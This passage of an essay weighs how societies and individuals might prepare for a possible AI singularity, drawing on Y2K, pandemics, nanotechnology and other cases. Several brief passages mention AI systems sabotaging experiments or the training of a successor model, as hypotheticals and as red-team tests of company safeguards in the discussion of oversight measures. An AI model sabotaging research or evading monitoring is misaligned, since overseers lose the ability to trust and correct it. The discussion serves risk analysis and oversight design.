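Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets a slower timetable in *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*. It asks organisations to identify what they need to replace and make a first plan by 2028, finish the most urgent work by 2031, and complete the rest by 2035. It warns that the work will outlast several changes of leadership in most large organisations, so Bratman's test of whether planners will follow through applies here too. It also points out that most of the work is good security practice anyway. A complete list of an organisation's old equipment, for example, is useful even if nobody ever builds a large quantum computer.

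Preparing for quantum computers is easier than preparing for superintelligence, partly because the remedy is known. Engineers know which encryption methods a quantum computer would break, and the American standards agency published replacements in 2024, so an organisation can estimate how long it would take to switch. Nobody knows how long it would take to learn to align a superintelligence. A long and uncertain lead time is a reason to start early, but without a known remedy, planners may spend the early years on the wrong one.

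### Will there be a warning?

People who want to wait for clearer signs of dangerous AI are counting on a warning early enough to prepare. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they won't get one.

In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so each person looked calm, and everyone took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

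People who see smoke coming under a door may hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky claims that there will be many signs that AGI is coming, but none that everyone will recognize together as a reason to act.

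One reason he gave is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Outsiders will be even more surprised, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders know less. He also argued that researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, but their work will always feel hard because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy.

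Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence, only two answered. One expected AI to stay below 80 percent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60 percent, and within a few months one had reached about 70 percent.

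Yudkowsky's evidence shows that confident long forecasts deserve little trust, but his historical cases are selected. Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous because the breakthroughs came soon afterward, and Yudkowsky agrees that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He also cites a survey in which one group of researchers estimated that machines would be able to do all occupations in 121 years, while a different group estimated that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people in 44 years. He takes this as a sign that the researchers had no real model. Readers of his essay pointed out that the first group had first given dates for a series of easier jobs, so they may have felt the last date had to be much later.

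Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would ever be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. That prediction now looks doubtful, since the heads of leading AI companies talk openly about automating their own researchers within a few years. But he allowed that this might happen very shortly before the end, so he could say that the end is now near, and it would be hard to prove him wrong in advance.

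His prediction about agreement has held up better. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have since done all of these, but none was widely taken as such a sign. Each success can mean either that AI has become more general or that the task was easier than it looked, and sceptics can always choose the second explanation.

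In Yudkowsky's essay, a fire alarm works, even though it is usually false, because people have agreed beforehand what to do when it rings. A somewhat arbitrary sign of AI progress could work the same way if governments and companies agreed in advance how to respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose one such sign, the point at which AI automates half the labour of machine-learning researchers. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that schools drill children to respond to fire alarms, and suggested that training might matter more than finding the perfect signal. Another proposed asking researchers now which sign would alarm them, and a third wanted to ask them how much advance warning it would give.

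Detecting any such sign requires measurements, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen. Some, such as the share of a company's research budget spent on computers instead of people, track how much research AI is doing. Others track how well people are supervising it. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, list what AI systems may do without approval, and count the errors in AI-written work that reviewers missed. They could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of their own systems and measure how often their safeguards detect the sabotage.

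The measures are meant to estimate what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. No single measure is enough. AI systems may be making more of the important decisions because they have become reliable, but if the error rate is also rising, the company has a problem. Some measures also change earlier than others. Tests of research ability can show that automation is becoming possible before it happens, but not how close it is. Staff numbers and budgets change only once automation is under way.

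*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that this proposal has no "crisp gate" for deciding when automation has gone too far. Companies that report such figures, including Anthropic, have not proposed thresholds at which they would limit anything either. For now, tracking these figures is like watching a river gauge without having decided at what water level to put up flood boards.

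A mark would help only with measures that are quick enough. In the calculation with r at about 1.4, progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast. A mark at the start of that period would leave enough time to restrict access to a model or bring in extra staff, but probably not to negotiate a treaty. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a rule that companies must wait before using a new model for AI research. Such a rule would lengthen the warning instead of shortening the lead time.

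### How much should a society spend?

The small example used invented numbers, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts more realistic ones into a similar model. When American government agencies set safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000. The money might not remove the risk, so it doesn't follow that anyone should spend that much.

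In his model, a typical person gives up part of each year's income to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years. Spending removes some of the risk, at a decreasing rate:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, x is spending as a share of income, and α is how well the spending works. Jones sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent its entire output for one year. The person stops spending when another dollar of consumption today is worth as much as the extra chance of surviving that the dollar would buy. When spending is small, the best share of income is roughly

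s ≈ φ·δ₀·v − 1/(ξT),

where T is the length of the period in years and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from 180 years and ends up with about 120 after allowing for ageing and discounting.

With a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, the first term is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 60 percent of a year's income. With ξ at one half and T at 10, the second term is 20 percent. The difference is 40 percent, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate, because people who had already given up that much would badly miss the next dollar. The full model gives 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

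| Input | Baseline | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (share 20%) | 20.8% (share 80%) |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (part 20%) | 12.5% (part 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
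| Years until the danger | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

When spending on preparation is more effective, it doesn't always make sense to spend more. At 80 percent effectiveness, a smaller budget removes most of the risk that can be removed, so further spending adds little.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, or about $6,900 a year for each American. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest.

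The model is most sensitive to this drop to zero. Spending nothing is best when ξT multiplied by the first term of the formula is less than 1. In the baseline, this product is 5 × 0.6, or 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. Jones has no data for the two inputs that describe how well the money works. He chose middling values and varied them, which is reasonable, but these inputs largely decide the answer. The average of 8.1 percent is taken over the best choices of people who each know their own inputs, so it is not a recommendation for someone who doesn't know which run they are in.

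The model also leaves out warnings. The person in it spends at the same rate throughout and learns nothing along the way, so the result can't show whether to spend in the first year or the ninth. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't give an exact figure. But his argument supports the weaker conclusion that a society that takes a 1 percent risk seriously and knows of a way to reduce it should probably spend a noticeable part of its income on doing so.

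### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A well-known weakness of expected-value reasoning is that a tiny probability can justify any sacrifice if there is no limit to the possible loss. Suppose a stranger says he will kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a billion, but a billionth of a trillion is still a thousand lives, so apparently you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and people sometimes accuse those who prepare for a singularity of reasoning this way.

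The accusation doesn't fit Jones's baseline. He counts only people already alive and values their lives as agencies do for road safety. In his model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent. With his other inputs at baseline, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.25 percent. AI researchers give much higher probabilities. In a survey he cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates may be badly wrong, but people don't usually ignore a 5 percent chance of dying.

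Counting future generations makes smaller risks worth preparing for. Jones considers a modest case with one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the stakes and raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP. The lowest risk that justifies spending falls in proportion, to about 0.08 percent. If a planner counts so many future people that the stakes are a million times the baseline, that cut-off falls to about one in 400 million, and almost any story about extinction would justify spending.

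Even when a catastrophe is fairly likely, the chance that a particular preparation prevents it can be tiny. The chance of the catastrophe may be 5 percent, but the chance that one person's donation prevents it may be one in ten billion. Acting on a small chance isn't absurd in itself, since people vote in national elections although one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. But nobody can tell whether a donation lowers the risk by one in ten billion or raises it by the same amount, because it might pay for research that makes AI safer or for research that speeds up a race. Multiplying so small an effect by a huge number gives a large expected value, but whether that value is positive or negative is still a guess.

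One proposed solution is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But then a company could take a one-in-a-thousand risk by dividing it into ten thousand steps, each below the limit. Another is to cap how bad an outcome can be, which defeats the mugger's argument but implies that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter. In practice, it seems sensible to ask whether a measure would still be worth its cost if only living people counted and the planner had to point to evidence that it works. The invented measure, which addresses an event with a 30 percent chance, passes that test easily.

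### If AI is an ordinary technology

The only loss considered so far from preparing unnecessarily is money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the loss could be much larger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control.

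"AI as Normal Technology" calls superintelligence, which is what most people want to prepare for, "incoherent as usually conceptualized". It raises a similar objection to AGI when the term means a system that can do all economically valuable work. Once machines can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to others, so the work that counts as economically valuable keeps changing. Forecasts can hide this problem. Forecasters on Metaculus gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95 percent chance by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams.

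"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that AI methods can improve suddenly, but that people can only turn them into useful products and adopt those products gradually.

- **Safety slows adoption.** Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of them still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. When hospitals did adopt a complex model to detect sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly reading the doctors' answer.
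- **Organisations change slowly.** Electric generators brought factories little benefit for almost forty years, until the owners rebuilt the factories around production lines and trained workers differently. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.
- **The world limits learning.** A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Drug trials and economic policies involve experiments on people, which societies won't allow machines to speed up freely.

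Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, which gives people time to adapt. They think this holds however fast AI methods improve, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. In that case, drastic measures that assume a superintelligence would be hard to control would "make things much worse". They recommend resilience, which means making societies better at absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever its source.

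If the measure in the invented example also does an amount of harm h in the 70 percent of futures where the event never comes, its net benefit falls from 2 to 2 − 0.7h. It is no longer worth taking if h is above about 2.9, which is less than a third of the damage it would avert in the other futures. A ban that kept useful medical software out of hospitals for twenty years could easily do that much harm, while a stock of spare generators would not. This kind of harm is also why drastic restriction did badly in the regret table.

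"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. Someone can agree that AI will most likely be an ordinary technology and still think there is a 30 percent chance that it won't be. To refute the case for preparing, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that this chance is too small or that the particular measure does too much harm.

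Because "superintelligence" is vague, planners have good reason to keep the word out of laws and triggers for action. They can instead use events they can measure or detect, such as a large jump in the pace of AI research or the discovery that an AI system has tampered with experiments. Similarly, a homeowner can decide to put up flood boards when the water reaches half a metre without defining a catastrophic flood.

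Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories. An intelligence explosion would require fast adoption in only a few AI companies, where the staff build the tools themselves and no regulator has to approve each use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a figure of 50 percent for the share of new code at Google that is AI-generated, and Anthropic's own figure is higher. The claim that risks come mainly from use is also weaker for these companies. If an AI system sabotages the training of its successor, the harm begins inside the company, before any customer has used the product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a more capable model still has to act in the outside world to do much damage, and that defenders can stop it there. This may be the central disagreement, and evidence about how electricity spread can't settle it.

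The same evidence also weakens the case for waiting. If hospitals take decades to adopt useful software, they may take nearly as long to adopt protection against attacks on it. Slow institutions delay every precaution that depends on them, but they delay the singularity only if it depends on them too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions and wrong about AI companies, it is more important to start early.

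The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want reducing uncertainty to be a major goal of policy, and the proposals for measuring automated research serve that goal whichever side turns out to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that governments must regulate new uses of AI with serious consequences. Resilience overlaps with MacAskill and Moorhouse's preference for measures that help with many problems at once, such as replacing old encryption, which governments have already begun. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example. After automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These are conditional plans with a published trigger, and they work without anyone predicting the next crash.

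## What happened when people prepared for other predicted breaks?

Nobody can say yet whether governments are right to replace their encryption before anyone has built a large quantum computer. There has been more time to see whether some older preparations worked. The five cases here range from a computer fault, for which engineers knew the exact date and remedy, to a message from another civilisation, which may never come.

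### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers wrote years with two digits. They didn't expect their programs to still be in use in 2000, when computers would read 00 as 1900. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) repeats a story about a British shop that turned away tinned meat in the late 1980s because the meat was due to expire in 2000 and the shop's computer calculated that it was nearly ninety years old.

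The historian Zachary Loeb, interviewed in KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), dates the computer industry's alarm to a 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000". Predictions ranged from wrong bills to a chain of failures in power, telephones and banking.

Engineers preparing for the year 2000 knew when the problem would occur and how to fix it. They could rewrite every year with four digits, or have programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. The second method was cheaper but only postponed the problem. They could also test a system by setting its clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. The same test at a Chrysler car factory caused the security system to stop letting anyone in or out.

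John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort, put the cost of fixes at $200 billion worldwide, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites higher estimates of $320 billion from the research firm IDC and $500 billion from a journalist at *Newsweek*.

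Not much went wrong on the day. Thomas's list of reported failures includes fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns, a two-and-a-half-hour loss of American satellite intelligence and a $91,250 bill for a rented film. One failure did serious harm. A computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

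### Did the work cause the calm?

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that organisations wasted most of the money. He had said so in newspapers before 1 January 2000, so his view was not hindsight. His main evidence is that countries that did little also had little trouble. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have fixed failures as they occurred, and made thorough repairs in advance only to the few systems that could not stop even briefly. Many small American businesses did roughly this. In surveys before the date, more than 70 percent of companies reported that they had already had year 2000 faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

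Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed by then, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate is slightly too confident. If two critical failures had been expected in 2000, about one would have been expected in 1999, and the chance of seeing none that year would have been better than one in three. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against hundreds of them in 2000 but weak evidence against a few.

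The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it looks. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, points out that the £1.6 million sceptics often gave as Italy's total spending paid only for the co-ordination office and left out the billions that Italian businesses and ministries spent on their own systems. Thomas quotes figures for each country's 1999 spending per telephone line, with lines as a rough measure of how much technology the country had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy therefore did perhaps half as much as the United States.

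Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Suppliers sent corrected software to all their customers, and automatic tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin replies that Australia could therefore have waited too. That is a fair point about Australia, but not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the first tools.

The best evidence of exaggeration concerns the small chips inside lifts, pumps and other machines, which people feared most because they were hard to reprogram. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. By then organisations had spent most of the money.

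Estimates of how much Y2K spending was wasted vary. Barton reports in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC put the waste at $70 billion, about a fifth of its estimate of worldwide spending. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on the preparations, told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was not. Nobody has done the audit that could settle this. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee declared the federal spending justified without knowing whether agencies had wasted any of it.

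Even so, the plan passes all four tests. The planners' beliefs were consistent, and the repairs worked. Most companies aimed to finish a year early, and they carried out the plan, partly because auditors threatened not to approve the accounts of companies that didn't. The tests could not detect the false belief about the chips, which made the plan more expensive than necessary.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

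Suppose people think a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real. If it is real, the chance of disaster is 90 percent if nobody prepares and 5 percent if people prepare thoroughly. If it isn't real, nothing happens whether or not they prepare. If the predicted day then passes without disaster, the chance that the threat was real falls only to about 49 percent if people prepared thoroughly, but to about 9 percent if nobody did.

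A lack of disruption in a country that prepared well is therefore almost no evidence about the threat, and the better the preparation works, the less anyone can learn from the result. People argued so much about Italy because they needed an unprepared country for comparison, and Italy had half prepared.

The result doesn't settle the question, so people tend to judge by whatever is easiest to remember. Loeb says they remember the wild warnings and that not much happened. If you do what a crisis requires, he says, people will often remember it as a joke. An article in The Conversation criticizes the way opponents of climate policy and vaccination now cite the year 2000 as proof that nobody should trust experts.

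The same uncertainty protects people who sell useless precautions. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended complete repairs ran almost no risk, because they could always credit the calm to the repairs. A manager who recommended waiting would have saved some money if right but could have faced a lawsuit if wrong. Quiggin argues that in countries where such lawsuits are common, this pushed organisations to spend too much, and nobody inside them had a reason to object.

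Better evidence comes from tests done before the event and from systems that nobody fixed. The Swedish test showed that repairs at that plant prevented a shutdown, though it didn't show that a shutdown would have hurt anybody. The chip tests showed that a different fear was mostly unfounded. Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when considering candidates for sainthood. He also wants governments to evaluate prevention programmes afterwards. Governments are reluctant to do this because an evaluation can only embarrass people who have just announced a success.

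### Pandemics

Before 2020, public health experts were sure another pandemic would come but didn't know when, or which germ would cause it. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. COVID-19 appeared within weeks. Countries had built the capacities behind those scores, such as laboratories and disease reporting, over decades and paid for them from many budgets, so there is no single cost to compare with the outcome.

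The first comparisons of countries' pandemic preparedness scores with their COVID-19 outcomes reflected badly on the scores. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither score was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* found that countries with higher scores had more deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the Global Health Security index had failed its first real test.

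However, *Global ecological analysis* also found more deaths in countries with more doctors per person, and the doctors are very unlikely to have caused them. Countries with many doctors tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. They also count their dead more completely.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems in turn, using deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case. In the reported data, each additional 10 percent on the index was associated with a death rate 1.03 times as high. Adjusting for uncounted deaths lowered that figure to 0.93, and also adjusting for age lowered it to 0.90, or about 10 percent fewer deaths. The uncertainty range for the last figure is 0.81 to 1.00, which just includes the possibility of no effect.

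The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Possibly the virus reached busy, well-connected countries first, and their preparations helped more once they had programmes such as vaccination to organise. But a correlation across so few countries can't show that preparation reduced deaths.

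Other careful research gives less support to preparing. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* compared twelve indicators of preparedness with infection and fatality rates in 177 countries and found no meaningful link after adjusting for age, wealth and other differences. People's trust in their government and in one another was more closely linked to infection rates.

The index probably measured something useful, but it was a poor guide to which countries would cope. It recorded what governments had, and much depended on whether they used it and whether the public cooperated. The United States had the highest score, and more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. On the four tests, many countries had suitable means and had built them in time, but did not follow the plan when the pandemic came.

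### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines small enough to put individual molecules in place. They could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. MIT Technology Review reports that he expected such machines within a few decades. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape and turn living things into more machines, which people came to call grey goo.

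That same year Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to organise discussion of what the technology would do to society. Around 2000 the institute published guidelines advising developers, among other things, not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and to make any self-copying machine depend on a fuel or part that does not occur in nature.

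Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded a second organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in 2002. They thought the technology might arrive as early as 2010, and almost certainly by the first half of the 2020s. They listed thirty studies that somebody needed to do first and favoured one international development programme over a race.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could not work. He said an assembler's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery that has no fingers, but the two never agreed.

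In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler changed their account of the danger. They argued that a desktop-sized factory could make things without any free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so grey goo was unlikely to happen by accident and deliberate misuse was a more serious worry. Ord's argument about nearsightedness applies here, because less than twenty years after Drexler's book, rules against runaway replicators no longer addressed what he and Phoenix thought was the main problem.

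Forty years after the book, nobody has built an assembler. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had largely stopped work by the early 2010s. The Foresight Institute still operates, but with a broader purpose. Its Charity Navigator profile, *The Foresight Institute*, describes support for science "too ambitious or interdisciplinary for legacy institutions" and doesn't mention nanotechnology.

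The preparation cost little because it was mostly meetings and documents from two small charities. The beliefs behind it were consistent, and some of its rules could have worked if developers had adopted them. Its weak point was timing, because the guidelines came decades before anyone could have broken them, and the people who would have kept them up to date moved on. Bratman would not call their moving on a failure of stability, because they had good reason to reconsider. But if the guidelines have been forgotten by the time someone builds an assembler, say in 2045, they won't help.

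### A message from another civilisation

Astronomers who listen for radio signals from other civilisations don't know whether one will ever arrive, or what it would contain. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a declaration on what to do if they detect one. Under it, an astronomer who finds a possible signal first asks other observatories to check it. If they confirm it, the astronomer informs colleagues worldwide and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, then makes the data public. Nobody replies until there has been international consultation.

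The academy adopted a shorter version in 2010, which requires agreement from a broadly representative body, such as the United Nations, before any reply. In 2025 members of its committee presented a draft third version, meant to account for social media and additional search methods. The effort has required little more than its volunteers' time.

No confirmed signal has arrived, but false ones have tested the plan. In two cases, astronomers identified the false signal, but news of it leaked before they had finished checking. In 1997 a *New York Times* reporter called about a promising signal that turned out to come from a spacecraft that observes the sun. In December 2020 the *Guardian* reported another, from the direction of the nearest star to the sun. The researchers concluded in 2021 that it was interference from human technology.

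The plan succeeds within its limits because its aim is modest. It covers who should check an alien signal, who should hear about it and who may answer, and people can decide those things without knowing what the message says. It doesn't try to work out what the message would mean for religion or politics. But the declaration binds nobody, and anyone with a large enough transmitter could reply immediately.

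Of the five, this is the closest to a plan for what lies beyond Vinge's prediction horizon, but distance makes it much easier. A reply to a signal from a hundred light years away would take at least a century to arrive, so five years of consultation would do no harm. An intelligence explosion could be over in less than five years.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, thought he had found the date of Christ's return in the Bible. The Book of Daniel says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read each day as a year and the cleansing as the end of the world. He started from a Persian decree of 457 BC, subtracted 457 from 2,300 and got 1843. This was a year too early, because there was no year zero. After his first dates passed, one of his followers, Samuel Snow, settled on 22 October 1844.

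Tens of thousands of people believed that Christ would return on 22 October 1844. Some left their crops in the fields, closed their shops or gave away their property, while others paid off debts and made peace with their neighbours. Nothing happened that day, which Adventists still call the Great Disappointment. Many people left the movement. Others decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

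The Millerites passed two of the tests that other planners failed. Their conduct was consistent with their beliefs, since a person who is certain that the world will end on a given day doesn't need food for the day after. They also carried out their plan when the day came, whereas many governments failed to carry out their pandemic plans in 2020.

Nothing the Millerites did could change whether or when the event happened. They could at most hope to be ready for it, and they believed that repenting and warning others would help. Given those beliefs, these steps served their end, which is all Bratman requires. They could perhaps also have met the stricter means-end test by explaining how repentance would help. Leaving the harvest in the ground only demonstrated their faith, and it would ruin them if they were wrong. Paying a debt was sensible whatever happened on the 22nd.

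People sometimes compare those who expect a singularity with the Millerites. The comparison is fair for someone who stops saving because they expect the world to be unrecognisable in 2030, but not for an engineer who tests whether an AI system follows its instructions. The engineer's work can affect the outcome, and it is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

### What five cases can show

These cases were chosen because they differ from one another, and they are famous partly because something about them was dramatic. A selection that included the treaty phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would make preparation look better. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often preparation succeeds. Even if five cases had been drawn at random and two had clearly succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

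Successful prevention also skews the selection of cases. When a pandemic kills millions of people, preparation clearly fell short, but one that someone stops in the first village may never get a name. A list of well-known cases will therefore contain too many failures, and some of its successes will look like false alarms.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The year 2000 repairs refute some people's claim that societies never spend heavily on preventing a disaster until it has happened once. The astronomers' declaration shows that people can plan for an event whose date and content are unknown. COVID-19 showed that a country can have good laboratories and written plans and still not be ready. The Millerites showed that a plan can be unsound even when the people following it are sincere and resolute.

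None of these cases resembles a singularity closely enough to predict how preparing for one would go. The date of a singularity is uncertain, as with a pandemic, and some experts doubt that it is possible, as Smalley did with assemblers. No one has a remedy comparable to the four-digit years used to fix the Y2K problem. In 1999, each bank could also repair its own computers without a careless competitor undoing the work, but a careful AI developer can't prevent a less careful rival from starting an intelligence explosion that affects everyone.

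It would also be harder to tell afterwards whether preparing for a singularity had worked. Engineers can test some safeguards in advance, but they can't rehearse the event itself, as they did for Y2K by setting computer clocks forward. After Y2K, people could compare well-prepared countries with Italy, which had prepared less. A singularity would affect every country, prepared or not, so that comparison wouldn't be possible.

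## What should an individual who expects a singularity do about savings and work?

People who expect a singularity disagree about what to do with their money, much as the Millerites did in October 1844, when some left their crops in the fields and others paid off their debts. In *Planning for the End of the Era* (2011), Joshua Fox, a software manager at IBM who expected a singularity himself, compared the advice that believers were giving and found "no coherent direction." He thought that people who saw a singularity coming ought to be able to beat the stock market, but while some of them said that investing for it was essential, others said that it made retirement savings pointless.

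### Opposite advice from the same belief

Fox traced much of the disagreement to the three schools of thought about the singularity that Yudkowsky had distinguished. Someone who expects accelerating change might buy shares as early as possible, because wages would fall and the owners of machines would gain as machines replaced workers. But someone who also believes, as Kurzweil does, that the new wealth will soon reach everyone could conclude that there is no need to save, since extra wealth would matter little if everyone were rich. Kurzweil himself did not draw that conclusion, and one of his ventures was a hedge fund.

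The prospect of a much longer life also gives reasons both for and against saving. A person who expects to live for centuries needs more savings. Fox suggested buying an annuity, an insurance contract that pays an income for life, before insurers realise how long their customers will live. But an annuity becomes worthless if insurance companies and money cease to exist long before the customer dies.

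Someone who believes in an event horizon has no reason to think that money will matter beyond it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks the outcome will be very good or very bad, that a pension won't matter either way, and that work done now could affect which outcome occurs. Fox reported that employees of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no retirement savings plan and spent their own time trying to improve the odds of a good outcome, which he took as proof of their sincerity. But a small charity might lack a pension plan for other reasons, so its absence is weak evidence of what the staff believed.

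Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, told the 2007 Singularity Summit to look for investments that do well in both very good and very bad futures, and to ignore the outcomes in between. One example was insurance companies, which profit when things go well and which governments have to rescue in a disaster. If civilisation collapses, no investment matters. But a government can rescue a company without rescuing its shareholders. A year later the American government saved the insurer AIG and took almost 80 percent of it, and the shareholders lost most of their money.

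Fox called knowledge that leads to contradictory conclusions "worse than useless". That seems too harsh, because the believers who contradicted one another also disagreed about who would own the new wealth and whether anyone would survive.

### Four futures

Dividing the future into four cases makes these disagreements easier to see. The last column gives invented values for a dollar saved now, where a dollar spent now is worth 1.

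| Future | What savings would do | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity | Pay for old age, as they do today | 1.5 |
| Abundance for all | Almost nothing, because everyone has enough | 0 |
| Wages fall and wealth matters more | Replace lost wages | 4 |
| Extinction | Nothing | 0 |

Saving matters only in the first and third futures. If a saved dollar were worth 1.5 times as much in both as a dollar spent now, saving would be better than spending whenever their combined probability was above two thirds. If people got more enjoyment from spending now, the threshold would be higher.

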